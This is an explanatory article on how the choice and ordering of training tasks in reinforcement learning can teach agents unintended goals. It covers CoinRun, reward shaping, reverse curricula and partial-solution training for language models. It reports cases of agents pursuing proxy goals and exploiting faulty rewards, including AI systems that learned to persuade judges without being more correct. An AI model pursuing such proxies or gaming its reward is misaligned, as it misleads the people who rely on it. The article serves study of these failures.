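# Choosing an AI agent's training tasks and the risk of teaching it unintended goals

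## How an agent can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, its environment returns a number called the reward, and a training algorithm makes the actions that led to high reward more likely in future. This is difficult when reward is rare, because the agent's experience can't distinguish good actions from bad ones until it has succeeded once by luck. On a hard task, that may never happen. Designers often respond by changing the tasks rather than the algorithm. They start the agent near the goal, or use a program that picks tasks suited to the agent's current skill. Both changes affect what the agent experiences in training, and an agent can learn an unintended goal from its experience even when every reward was correct.

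### A maze with one reward

In a simple example, an agent moves through a grid maze one square at a time from a starting square. It gets a reward of 1 when it reaches the exit and 0 at every other step. An episode is one run, which ends at the exit or at a time limit. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. Its return is the total reward it collects in an episode, usually discounted so that later reward counts for less. With discounting, a reward r at step t adds γ^t × r to the return, where γ is slightly below 1. If γ = 0.99, reaching the exit after 20 steps gives a return of about 0.82, and after 100 steps about 0.37, so the best policy takes the shortest route. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

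The reward in this maze is sparse, because it is zero at almost every step. An untrained policy explores, meaning that it tries out actions, more or less at random. It soon finds the exit of a small maze this way but practically never finds the exit of a very large one, and every failed episode ends with the same total reward of zero.

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) used a toy puzzle to show how quickly the problem grows. The agent sees a row of n bits, flips one per step, and receives a penalty of 1 at each step until the row matches a target. Every extra bit doubles the number of possible rows. A standard algorithm solved the puzzle only up to 13 bits. Past 40 bits, where there are more than a trillion rows, standard methods are bound to fail because the agent will practically never receive anything but the penalty. Techniques that push the agent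 toward unfamiliar states do not help much, because the agent already visits plenty of different rows and there are too many to cover.

Language models meet the same barrier when developers train them on hard problems and reward only a correct final answer. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to one problem and reinforces each answer according to how far it scores above the group's average. If every answer scores zero, none differs from the average, so the model does not change. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) defines a hard problem as one that a model fails in all 64 attempts, and reports that training directly on such problems yields little or no improvement. *POPE* (2026) reports a similar result for methods that reward a model for varying its output word by word. Long training without these methods eventually earned some reward on about 6% of a set of hard problems. Adding them made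 a similarly small number solvable and destabilized training.

Adding easier tasks can help an agent learn when it never earns a reward on the hard ones, but the choice of easier task matters a good deal. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) gave a small language model a star-shaped graph with ten arms, each ten nodes long, and asked for the path from the centre to a named tip. The model never succeeded under any of four training methods, three of which were designed for sparse rewards. When they made half of the training set smaller stars, with five arms of five nodes, the model learned to solve the large ones with plain reinforcement learning.

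Two other kinds of easy graph failed. With two-armed stars in the mix, the model learned to check about two branches and then answer. With arms only two nodes long, it learned to look up the answer in the list of connections and showed no sign of backtracking on the harder graphs. In both cases the training reward levelled off near 0.5, because the model solved only the easy half of the data. These are shortcuts in method more than wrong goals, but they show that easy tasks can teach a habit that doesn't work on harder ones.

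### Many levels, and how often each one appears

An agent that trains in a single maze can memorize the route, so designers use many mazes. A level is one task instance, such as a maze layout with its start and exit positions. The training distribution gives each level's probability of appearing in training, and its support is the set of levels with a probability above zero. A level outside the support never appears, however long training lasts.

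The simplest way to use many levels is domain randomization, which draws levels at random from a fixed distribution throughout training. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) gave an early account of the idea for robot vision in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*. They trained an object detector on simulated images with random textures, lighting and camera positions, and with up to ten irrelevant objects on the table. They reasoned that with enough variety in the simulator, the real world might look to the detector like another variation. The detector then located real objects to within 1.5 cm on average, with no further training on real images.

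That work concerned recognizing objects and involved no reward, but the recipe carries over to levels. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call it the standard technique for reinforcement learning in complex environments. In symbols, domain randomization seeks the policy π that maximizes

E<sub>θ∼Λ</sub> [ V(π; θ) ],

where θ is a level, Λ is the fixed training distribution and V(π; θ) is the expected return of the policy in that level. The objective is an average, and rare levels carry little weight in an average. If returns run from 0 to 1 and some kind of level makes up 1% of the distribution, a policy that fails on all of them loses at most 0.01. Training may never get round to correcting an error that cheap.

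*Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Narvekar, Peng and colleagues, 2020) defines a curriculum as a way of organizing an agent's experience to speed up or improve learning. The designer can set the curriculum before training begins. Andrychowicz and colleagues did this crudely when they taught a simulated robot arm to lift a box to a point in the air. They started half of the training episodes with the box already in the gripper, because at first they could not train the arm without that help.

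An adaptive curriculum changes the training distribution in response to the student's measured performance. The student is the agent being trained, and the teacher is the process that selects or builds levels and keeps adjusting how likely the student is to see each one. The reward within each level can stay the same, but changing the mix of levels changes how much reward the student loses on average from a given mistake.

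### Wrong goal, wrong reward, or no skill

Suppose a lamp hangs above the exit in every training maze. The true goal, the objective the designer intends, is to reach the exit. "Go to the lamp" is a proxy goal, a different objective that calls for nearly the same behaviour in most training levels. Both goals earn the same return in these mazes, so even a correct reward cannot favour one over the other. A maze with its lamp over a dead end would be a distinguishing level, meaning a level in which some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal does badly by the true goal. If training contains no such maze, which goal the agent learns depends mainly on the inductive bias of the network and the algorithm, their built-in tendency to settle on some solutions before others.

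Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent trained with a correct reward acts competently in new situations but pursues a proxy goal instead of the intended one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) identifies two conditions it requires. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that still work in a new setting, and some proxy must correlate with the true goal during training but diverge from it later. Both conditions are easy to meet, but meeting them does not guarantee the failure. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are easier to detect than the true goal or that provide more frequent feedback.

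Reward misspecification is a different fault, in which the reward itself is wrong and favours something the designer did not want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which AI systems learned from feedback on their answers. The people judging the answers then found them more convincing, although the systems were right no more often than before. The systems became more persuasive because the feedback rewarded persuasion. Langosco and colleagues give a fairly clean way to tell the two faults apart in a footnote, which is to score the bad behaviour with the reward function used in training. The behaviour scores well under misspecification and badly under goal misgeneralization.

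An agent can also score badly because it is incompetent, so the reward alone cannot distinguish incompetence from a wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both in a single agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not initially know, and in training it often had a partner that visited them in the correct order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is ordinary incompetence. When they replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent steered skilfully round the obstacles and followed it from one penalty to the next, even though it could observe the reward. Doing nothing or moving at random would usually have earned a reward of 0 or 1, so the agent's skill made the outcome worse.

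The two 2022 papers distinguish competent from incompetent behavior differently. Langosco and colleagues compare how probable a policy's paths through the environment would be if they came from an agent optimizing some reward, and if they came from a fixed rule with no aim. They count the policy as misgeneralizing if its test reward is low and its paths are more probable under the first explanation. They tested this on artificial paths in a 20-by-20 grid. Paths that led efficiently to the goal's old position received a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, while paths that wandered at random until they met a memorized route received 0.07. The calculation requires a prior over all possible goals and soon becomes intractable in larger environments. The definition also sets no threshold for "low" reward.

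Shah and colleagues instead ask whether a little extra tuning would enable the model to do the intended task in the new setting. If it would not, they class the failure as one of capability. They define a goal as a description of behaviour, which doesn't imply that the network contains a desire or a stored objective. That seems the safer way to interpret all these experiments.

### The coin at the end of the level

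The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple platform game that generates its levels automatically. The agent starts at the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives a reward of 10 and is the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, then tested them on levels where it was in a random reachable spot. The agents still dodged the hazards, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

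By default, the agents trained on 100,000 different levels for 200 million time steps, so they saw plenty of variety in terrain and enemies. But the coin was always at the right end of the level, so nothing in training distinguished "get the coin" from "go right".

The researchers then trained more agents with the coin placed at random in some share of the training levels. A share of just 2% greatly reduced how often agents missed the coin and ran on to the end, and larger shares reduced it further. This is striking because an agent that always ran right would have lost at most 0.2 points out of 10 per episode on average, and somewhat less in practice, since it would have bumped into some of the coins on its way. Training on average reward can evidently correct a rare error that lowers the average only slightly, at least when the intended goal is as easy to learn as "touch the coin". In a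 maze experiment from the same paper, however, agents kept relying on location until the target's position varied over quite a large region.

Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment with a different training algorithm. They varied the coin's position slightly in every level, placing it somewhere in the rightmost 20%, rather than moving it anywhere in a few levels. They averaged the results over 1,000 test episodes and ten random seeds. Agents trained this way went on to collect coins anywhere in the level, while agents trained with the coin fixed at the end again ran past it. Small variation in every level therefore worked, as wide variation in a few levels had before.

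An agent running right will hit some coins by accident, so both teams also measured how often an agent collects a coin it cannot see. In the replication, the agents trained on fixed coins earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, which suggests that the coin had almost no effect on their behaviour. Langosco and colleagues found a slightly larger effect, since even their agents trained only on fixed coins missed the coin less often than an agent unable to see it would have.

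The agents' behaviour fits both "go right" and "go to the wall", so it is harder to tell which proxy they had learned. The training algorithm in the original experiment uses an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates future return. The critic's estimates were high at the end of the level, and a comparison on 950 images showed that they hardly changed when a coin was present. The researchers then built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, but in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept moving right. A single training run with a correct reward had thus produced two proxies, "go to the wall" in the critic and "go right" in the policy.

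These experiments established that the failure exists and gave it a definition. They provide little evidence of how common it is, and Shah and colleagues concede that many of the known examples were built to display it. In CoinRun, someone had already worked out that the coin's position needed to vary. Shah and colleagues think the main difficulty with relying on more diverse training data is anticipating every relevant kind of variation before an agent is in use.

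An automatic teacher might take over some of that work. If it searched for levels with high regret, meaning the best return achievable in a level minus the student's return there, it would favour levels where the student runs past the coin. A teacher that scored levels differently could instead cut the share of such levels from 2% to zero, for instance by favouring levels the student is already learning to finish. Does adaptive selection create proxy goals that a fixed distribution would not have taught, and does it make goal misgeneralization more or less likely than domain randomization does? Does a teacher that seeks out a student's weaknesses repair them, or exploit them in ways that teach the student something else?

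## Shaping the reward and shaping the task

Animal trainers faced the problem of rare rewards long before computer scientists did. A dog may go a very long time before it happens to touch a cupboard handle with its nose, and until then the trainer has nothing to reward. *How to Teach Animals* (1951), by the psychologist B. F. Skinner, describes a solution. The trainer first rewards any movement, then only turning toward the cupboard, then only moving closer to it, and finally only movements that bring the nose near the handle. The trainer marks each success immediately with a clicking toy, then gives the dog a scrap of food. Delaying the click by even one second spoils much of the effect. Skinner estimated that a beginner could usually manage this in five minutes.

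This method is called shaping. According to Peterson, in *The World's First Look at Shaping*, Skinner and two students first did it by hand in 1943, when they taught a pigeon to bowl, and Skinner's 1951 article was the first to use the word in print. He had probably never trained a dog this way when he wrote the article. *Look* magazine tested him by asking him to make a young Dalmatian named Agnes run up a wall. He taped horizontal stripes to the wall to judge the height of her jumps, rewarded only higher and higher ones, and succeeded within 20 minutes.

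Based on the photographs, Peterson suspects that Agnes was jumping at the stripes on the wall. Skinner had put them up for his own use, but she could see them every time she earned a cube of beef. If Peterson is right, she learned a proxy goal even though the rewards were correct, and Skinner could have discovered this only by testing her at a wall without stripes.

Skinner also described shaping that goes wrong because of the reward. A busy mother ignores her child's quiet requests and answers when the child raises its voice. The child gets louder, she gets used to the noise, and she then responds only to even louder requests. She is unintentionally running an adaptive curriculum that rewards the wrong behavior.

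Reinforcement learning researchers borrowed the word "shaping" and use it for two practices. Reward shaping adds extra reward for progress toward the goal. Task shaping changes the agent's tasks or start states and leaves the reward alone. Skinner's method falls between the two, since the dog's surroundings stay the same while the standard for earning food rises. *Loss Dynamics of Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning* (2023) places the original idea closer to curriculum learning than to modern reward shaping, and Narvekar and colleagues also count animal shaping as a curriculum. Skinner's trainer also stops rewarding early steps, so a dog that only faces the cupboard soon gets nothing, whereas a fixed bonus for progress has no such cut-off.

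### A bonus for progress

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving toward the goal but did not penalize it for driving away. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their account, in which the agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It earned rewards for roughly half of each circle, while it was getting closer to the distant goal. Circling scored well under the training reward, so this was reward misspecification rather than goal misgeneralization.

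The same problem can occur in a corridor with two squares, one next to the exit and the other one step further back. Suppose a designer adds a bonus of 1 for each step from the far square to the near one, and nothing for the step back. An agent that shuttles between them collects 1 every two steps for as long as the episode lasts, so its undiscounted return has no limit. Discounting doesn't solve this. With γ = 0.99, endless shuttling is worth 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …, or about 50, while walking straight out is worth about 2, including the bonus on the way.

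The natural repair is to charge as much for a retreat as the approach earned. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a theorem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and sets the bonus for moving from s to s′ at

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

By the theorem, adding such a bonus does not change which policies are optimal. In the corridor, let the far square have potential 0 and the near square potential 1. Without discounting, moving to the near square adds 1 to the reward and moving back subtracts 1, so the agent gains no net bonus however often it repeats the loop.

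The proof rests on a telescoping sum. Over an episode that passes through the states s<sub>0</sub>, s<sub>1</sub>, …, s<sub>T</sub>, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s<sub>1</sub>) − Φ(s<sub>0</sub>)] + γ[γΦ(s<sub>2</sub>) − Φ(s<sub>1</sub>)] + … + γ<sup>T−1</sup>[γΦ(s<sub>T</sub>) − Φ(s<sub>T−1</sub>)] = γ<sup>T</sup>Φ(s<sub>T</sub>) − Φ(s<sub>0</sub>).

Every state in between contributes its potential twice, added on arrival and subtracted on departure, so the two contributions cancel. The last state's term disappears if the designer sets the potential to zero wherever an episode can end. (Otherwise, the agent may gain by ending in one place rather than another.) In an episode that never ends, discounting shrinks the last term to nothing. Only −Φ(s<sub>0</sub>) remains, which the agent cannot influence because it depends only on the start state. The bonus therefore shifts every policy's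 expected return from a given state by the same amount, and the policies' ranking stays the same.

Klassen points out that the argument also applies to imperfect policies. If a policy's return from some state is 0.1 below the best possible without the bonus, it is exactly 0.1 below the best possible with the bonus.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, any change to the reward other than rescaling it or adding a potential-based bonus may make a poor policy optimal. They traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to bonuses that were not potential-based. According to the chapter *Reward Shaping*, Porteus had already shown in 1975 that potential-based bonuses preserve optimal policies, and the converse depends on an assumption about how states can follow one another. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterized the full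 set of reward transformations that preserve optimal policies.

The 1999 theorem assumes a fixed potential. In 2012, Devlin and Kudenko extended it to potentials that change over time, but many current methods revise the bonus while the agent learns, using updated value estimates or new human feedback. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) compares twelve families of adaptive reward methods and finds that no one has yet established how fast such a bonus can change before it destabilizes the learner.

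Under the theorem, a safe bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, but it may still do nothing to help training reach that policy. Klassen explains that the ideal potential is the best return achievable from each state, since it would let the agent see at once which moves are good. A designer who knew those returns would have little need to train the agent, so in practice designers use guesses such as the distance to the goal.

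Distance to the goal can be a poor measure of progress. *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot arm that must slide a ring down over a peg. If the reward depends on the ring's distance from the bottom of the peg, the arm learns to place the ring next to the peg and never learns to lift it over the top. A potential-based version of the same reward would make insertion optimal again, but it would still draw the arm toward the spot beside the peg early in training, and the arm might never discover the lift.

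### Easier tasks with the same reward

Florensa and colleagues avoided the problem by changing the task instead of the reward. They rewarded the arm only for success and started it close to the goal, then farther away as it improved. Changing the starting position is one of several ways to shape a task. *A Conceptual Framework for Externally-influenced Agents* (2020) also lists simplifying what the agent observes, removing some of its possible actions, and changing the dynamics, which are the rules for how the environment responds to an action.

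In *Ecological Reinforcement Learning*, Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues (2020) call changes to start states or dynamics "environment shaping". They studied agents that live one long life with no resets. In one task, making a salad from scattered ingredients, an unaided agent got stuck in the corners of the map and rarely earned any reward. In another, the agent had to pick up an axe and catch a deer. The researchers added tame deer that walked toward the agent. Once it had eaten those, only the deer that ran away were left, so the task got harder without anyone adjusting it. The researchers scored every agent in the original environment.

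Co-Reyes and colleagues base their explanation on a mismatch coefficient, which compares the states a good policy would visit with the states the agent visits in training. When reward is rare, an untrained agent almost never sees the states that matter. The coefficient can then be arbitrarily large, and the theoretical bound on training time grows with it. Making the task easier, for example with tame deer, brings the two sets of states closer together. They prefer this to reward shaping partly because the best policy for a shaped reward may not be best for the original task.

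Changing a task's dynamics may not avoid that danger. In another of their tasks, the agent must collect wood and metal from factory workers, who at first come to meet it. Standing still might be an excellent policy with those workers but would fail with workers who wander off. Changing only the start states is safer. Florensa and colleagues use a different start distribution in every round of training but always measure progress on the original one. They justify this by observing that a policy optimal under one start distribution is optimal under any other, "as long as their support coincide".

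The same result applies to the choice of levels. A maze's layout stays the same throughout an episode, so we can treat it as part of the state, along with the agent's position. Sampling a level is then one way of sampling a start state.

To prove this, let V(π; s) be the expected return of policy π from start state s, and let V<sub>max</sub>(s) be the highest expected return any policy can achieve from s. If the agent observes the full state, the best action depends only on the current state, not on the start state. A single policy can therefore take the best action in every state and so achieve V<sub>max</sub>(s) from every start state s.

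Now suppose that π has the best possible average return under a start distribution ρ. It must match the average of the policy that is best everywhere, so

Σ<sub>s</sub> ρ(s) [ V<sub>max</sub>(s) − V(π; s) ] = 0.

No bracket can be negative, because no policy beats the maximum. A sum of nonnegative terms is zero only if every term is zero, so V(π; s) equals V<sub>max</sub>(s) wherever ρ(s) is positive. Any other distribution with the same support puts weight only on those states, so π also has the best possible average under it.

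The quantity in the brackets is the regret of π in state s. An optimal policy has zero regret on every level that training can produce, even one that appears once in a million episodes. The proof requires only that training include every start state the agent will meet later. This condition is slightly weaker than equal supports, so the proof still holds if training adds starts right beside the goal.

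The full state has to include everything that affects the best choice, and it is easy to leave something out. The robot tasks, for example, have a time limit. A risky shortcut may be the only chance of reaching the goal with five steps left, while a long safe route may be better with fifty. An agent that does not observe the remaining time has to compromise between the two. The best compromise depends on how often each situation comes up, and a curriculum changes that frequency.

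A potential-based bonus doesn't change how far any policy falls short of optimal in any state, but a new start distribution can reverse the ranking of two imperfect policies if each does better than the other from some start states. Suppose policy P averages 0.9 in open mazes and 0.5 in cluttered ones, while policy Q averages 0.6 and 0.95. If nine mazes in ten are open, P averages 0.86 overall and Q about 0.64, but if nine in ten are cluttered, P averages 0.54 and Q about 0.92. Training would therefore favour different policies in the two cases, even though the reward is the same.

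### Five conditions, and what follows when one fails

The proof also doesn't involve any learning. It compares finished policies, but the order in which a student sees the same kinds of task can change the policy it finishes with. *Adaptive algorithms for shaping behavior* (Tong, Iyer and colleagues, 2023) simulates a student that must perform a sequence of actions, much as a dog learns to roll, fetch and then sit. One teacher added a step to the sequence whenever the student's success rate passed a threshold. Right after each increase, the student performed the familiar steps correctly but failed at the new one and received no reward, which weakened the steps it already knew.

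When an untrained student's chance of guessing each correct action fell below about 15%, this teacher failed abruptly and the student unlearned what it had mastered. Another teacher kept returning to shorter sequences before moving on, and its student still learned when that chance was about 12%. The order of tasks affected the student's final policy, although in these simulations the student lost a skill rather than acquiring a wrong goal.

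In the ideal case, choosing tasks cannot make an unintended policy optimal. If an adaptive curriculum teaches a proxy goal that leads to poor performance on the true goal, at least one of five conditions must have failed. Domain randomization can also violate most of them, though it keeps the weights on levels fixed. The maze where a lamp usually hangs over the exit shows what can happen under each condition.

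1. Training must find an exactly optimal policy. Real training stops short of that, and it may leave an error as cheap as following lamps when few lamps hang over dead ends. A teacher makes the error cheaper or costlier by changing how often such mazes appear.

2. The training distribution must include every level the agent will later face. If a teacher never shows a maze with its lamp over a dead end, following the lamp is a perfect policy in training, as running right was in CoinRun.

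3. The agent must observe everything that affects which action is best. If two mazes look identical from the start but have exits on opposite sides, the best it can do is favour the likelier side, and a teacher that shows one of them more often can teach it to go left or to go right.

4. The order of training must not affect the final policy. An agent that learns to follow lamps in easy early mazes may explore less afterwards, and so keep the habit when later mazes separate the lamp from the exit.

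5. The reward must be correct. The invariance holds for any reward, including the one that made the bicycle circle, so changing the start states would not have cured the circling. A teacher that looks for levels with high returns may even steer training toward those where the error in the reward pays best.

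## Starting near the goal: reverse curricula

An agent that starts one step from the exit of a maze will find it by chance within a few tries. Once it succeeds reliably, the designer can gradually move the start farther back. Narvekar and colleagues trace this idea to learning from easy missions, a method in which Asada and colleagues started a robot close to its goal and one step farther away in each new task. A position counted as closer if the goal looked bigger in the robot's camera image. Someone therefore had to devise a measure of distance for each task.

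### Growing the starts outward from the goal

Florensa and colleagues, whose robot arm had to lower a ring over a peg, replaced the distance measure with random movement. Their method, reverse curriculum generation, needs one example of a finished state, such as the ring at the bottom of the peg. Training then repeats a loop:

1. Take random walks from the current list of starts, which at first holds only the finished state. Each walk applies 50 random actions and records every state along the way. Collect 10,000 states like this and pick 200 of them at random.
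2. Add 100 starts from a store of earlier useful ones, so that the agent does not forget them.
3. Train the policy on episodes that begin from these states, each equally likely.
4. Use the same episodes to estimate how often the policy succeeds from each start. Keep the starts with a success rate between R<sub>min</sub> = 0.1 and R<sub>max</sub> = 0.9.
5. Put those starts in the store, and begin again with them as the new list.

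The success rate equals the agent's average undiscounted return, since the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal and the episode ends there. When the rate is below 0.1, the agent gets almost no reward, and when it is above 0.9, the agent has little left to learn. The walks use random actions rather than random positions because any state the arm reaches by moving is physically possible, while a small change to the angles of a seven-jointed arm can put its hand inside the table.

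The method rests on three assumptions. The designer can reset the agent to any state, which is easy in a simulator and hard with a real robot. The designer knows at least one goal state. Random actions can lead from the goal to every relevant start state and back. Making an omelette would violate the last assumption, because random actions can't turn a finished omelette back into a whole egg. Training would never include starts that come before such an irreversible step, so the guarantee that an optimal policy stays optimal under a new start distribution would not cover them.

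Florensa and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks. In two of them, a point and a four-legged robot each had to cross a maze. The other two were the ring task and a task in which the arm had to insert a key, turn it, push it and turn it back. With ordinary training, which drew starts uniformly from the whole test area, the agent reached the goal about 10% of the time on the ring task and 2% on the key task. The ring was already on the peg in about 14% of the ring task's test starts, so an agent that could only push the ring down would score roughly 10%. With the reverse curriculum, the agent learned both tasks from a wide range of distant starts. When the researchers removed the success-rate filter and kept every start, the agent still did better than with ordinary training but learned more slowly than with the filter.

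### Which side of the goal

In the point maze, ordinary training gave very uneven results because some policies learned to reach the goal from only one side. Few episodes succeed early on, and those may all start on the same side of the goal. The algorithm then pushes the policy to move in the same direction everywhere in the maze. An agent can therefore learn the unintended goal of moving in one direction, even when the reward is correct and the starting positions cover the whole maze. Florensa and colleagues argue that this is less likely when the starts surround the goal more evenly, and their agents' better learning curves fit that explanation.

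The starts do not always surround the goal, however. In *Parallelized Reverse Curriculum Generation*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained a robot arm to grasp an object and mapped the gripper positions from which it had learned to succeed. Two runs that differed only in their initial network weights produced quite different maps, each with dense and sparse regions. If the first successes cluster in one region, the next random walks begin there, and the store of useful starts fills with positions near it. In their version, the critic's estimates helped decide which starts to keep, so an error in the critic could reinforce this clustering. They trained several agents in parallel and periodically swapped the agents' critics, which improved performance and sped up learning.

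### Backwards along a demonstration

Starting points can also come from a recording of someone completing the task. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, used one for a video game in which random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps. They started the agent near the end of the recording and moved the starting point earlier whenever at least 20% of its attempts matched the recorded score from that point. The agent didn't have to copy the recorded moves as long as it scored as well.

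They explain the saving with a toy problem, a walk along a cliff with N positions, where one of two actions leads forward and the other over the edge. An untrained agent that starts at the beginning needs about 2<sup>N</sup> random steps to reach the reward. If it instead starts at the last position, and the starting point is moved back one position at a time, it has N choices to learn and needs on the order of N steps for each, or about N² in total. With N = 20, that is roughly a million steps compared with a few hundred.

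The trained agent scored 74,500 in the game, above the demonstration's 71,500. It picked up extra diamonds and used a reappearing key that Salimans and Chen had not known about. But when they made the game repeat the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, its average score fell to 10,000. Such disturbances also lower human scores, though by less. The drop reflects lost skill rather than a wrong goal, but it suggests the agent had learned little about situations off its usual route.

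*Backplay* (2018) describes a similar method and points out that it needs only the states in the recording, not the actions, and can train an agent to outplay a poor demonstrator. Demonstrations also help where random walks fail. Srinivasan, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues (2019), in *Automated curriculum generation for Policy Gradients from Demonstrations*, found that random walks in a small grid world often led straight back to the goal. They took starting states from 1,000 demonstrations instead, and their agent solved three levels that ordinary training could not. The method brought no benefit on the simplest levels or on large ones with long demonstrations, and it failed on one large level that ordinary training solved.

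Recorded states can also be chosen by criteria other than closeness to the goal. In *Accelerated Online Reinforcement Learning using Auxiliary Start State Distributions*, Mehra, Capone and Schneider (2025) used a maze whose two halves meet at a narrow bridge between pits of lava. They started episodes more often from states where the agent's attempts ended quickly, which were usually near the lava. Agents trained this way learned faster than agents trained by rival methods with 15 times as much demonstration data, and they also performed better from unfamiliar starting states.

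### Moving the goal instead

A designer can also leave the starting point unchanged and vary the goal. In each episode, a goal-conditioned agent receives a goal as input, such as coordinates to reach, and earns the reward for reaching that goal. It can practise nearby goals first and then a widening set. Narvekar and colleagues describe one such method, Goal GAN, which labels goals by whether the agent's success rate on them lies between a lower and an upper limit. It then trains a generator network to propose more goals like those within the limits.

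Where an agent starts still matters when it must practise without frequent resets. In *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning via Subgoal Curricula* (2021), such an agent travels to a chosen subgoal and attempts the real goal from there. To isolate the effect of the starting point, the researchers had the simulator place the agent directly at the subgoal. On a task of rearranging objects on a table, the agent performed better with these starts than with the task's usual starts or uniformly random ones.

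### Language models that begin partway through a solution

Free resets are a strong assumption for a robot, but language models satisfy it automatically. In the standard formulation, described in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and each action appends one token (a word or piece of a word). A designer can therefore start a model near the end of a mathematics problem just by pasting in most of a correct solution.

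*Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2024) was an early use of this idea and rewarded only the final outcome. *IRIS* (2026) applies it to mathematics in several languages. It turns each solution of n steps into n − 1 exercises that run from finishing the last step to writing the whole solution.

The length of the part of the solution that is given can also adapt to the model. In *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) reveal less of a solution after the model's average reward on that problem reaches a threshold, and more after it falls short. If a model gets each of n steps right with probability p, it solves the whole problem with probability p<sup>n</sup>. For ten steps at p = 0.5, that is about one attempt in a thousand. With the first nine steps revealed, half the attempts succeed,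 and the model can learn the last step before it has to do the last two.

They tested this on an artificial task with 16 linked steps, where random guessing gives a valid answer about once in 65,000 attempts. Their model learned it in under 700 training iterations. A model that first imitated the same examples and then trained with ordinary reinforcement learning earned only the small reward for correct formatting. But the method did not help models already tuned to follow instructions, or models whose earlier training had covered most of the problem types.

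In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether practice at finishing solutions teaches a model to begin them. They selected 1,000 problems that a model had failed in all 512 attempts, and kept sampling until they found one correct solution to each. They cut each solution at three random points, between 40% and 80% of the way through, and trained on these partial solutions together with the original problems. The model's first-attempt success rate on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 38.2% to 61.3%.

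Setlur and colleagues also proved that adding the partial solutions leaves the best policy for the original problems unchanged, provided that every solution is correct and that some optimal policy within the model's reach would write exactly those solutions. A solution counts as correct if its final answer is right, so a faulty argument that reaches the right number would pass the check, and the model would then practise continuing from it.

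In a separate test, the researchers trained the model only on partial solutions, and it still improved on whole problems. This transfer took much longer when every partial solution was nearly complete. The model also did not simply copy the methods it was shown. On one problem, about 90% of its answers at first used a theorem that appeared in many of the partial solutions. During training, the model used that theorem less and shifted towards a different one, which had initially appeared in fewer than 2% of its answers. This is good evidence that a model can abandon its initial method, but the researchers studied only two problems closely.

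Other researchers worry that a model will come to depend on the help. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, measure the danger for written hints. Let q be a question, h a hint and τ a correct answer that the model wrote with the hint in view. They define hint reliance as

ρ = log π(τ | q + h) − log π(τ | q),

which is large when the model would hardly ever have written τ without the hint. If the model succeeds with probability p<sub>h</sub> with the hint and p without it, and ρ<sub>c</sub> is the average reliance over its correct answers, then p ≥ p<sub>h</sub> e<sup>−ρ<sub>c</sub></sup>. With p<sub>h</sub> = 0.5, an average reliance of 1 guarantees at least 18% success without the hint, while an average of 7 guarantees only about 0.05%. "Try factoring the left-hand side" is a better hint by this measure than the factored expression itself. Xia and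 colleagues reward a second model for writing hints with low reliance.

*Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) argues that such dependence is not a problem in practice. Models scored 62.6 on average when training gradually withdrew the hints and 60.8 when the hints stayed throughout. That gap doesn't rule out dependence, since a model that relied on its hints would also score lower without them. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) reduces the mismatch directly. The model sees part of a solution while writing its attempts, but the training update adjusts what it would write after seeing only the problem.

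### Reverse, then forward

In *Depth Before Breadth*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied a reverse curriculum to language model agents that carry out household tasks in a text-based simulation (ALFWorld) and shop on a simulated website (WebShop). They began with a successful reference run for each training task. The agent started near the end of the run, and they moved the start back three steps each time the agent's success rate passed a threshold. Once the agent could reliably complete most tasks from their original starts, they began a forward stage, in which the agent's own actions took it into new situations and it practised finishing from there.

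In both stages, the researchers divided credit for success between the opening of an attempt and its continuation. They sampled eight short openings, found the distinct situations these led to, and tried two continuations from each situation. An opening earned credit if it led to a situation from which the agent often succeeded, and a continuation earned credit if it did better than the other one from the same situation. A model with 7 billion parameters reached 96.1% success on ALFWorld and 82.6% on WebShop, compared with 77.6% and 66.1% for plain GRPO.

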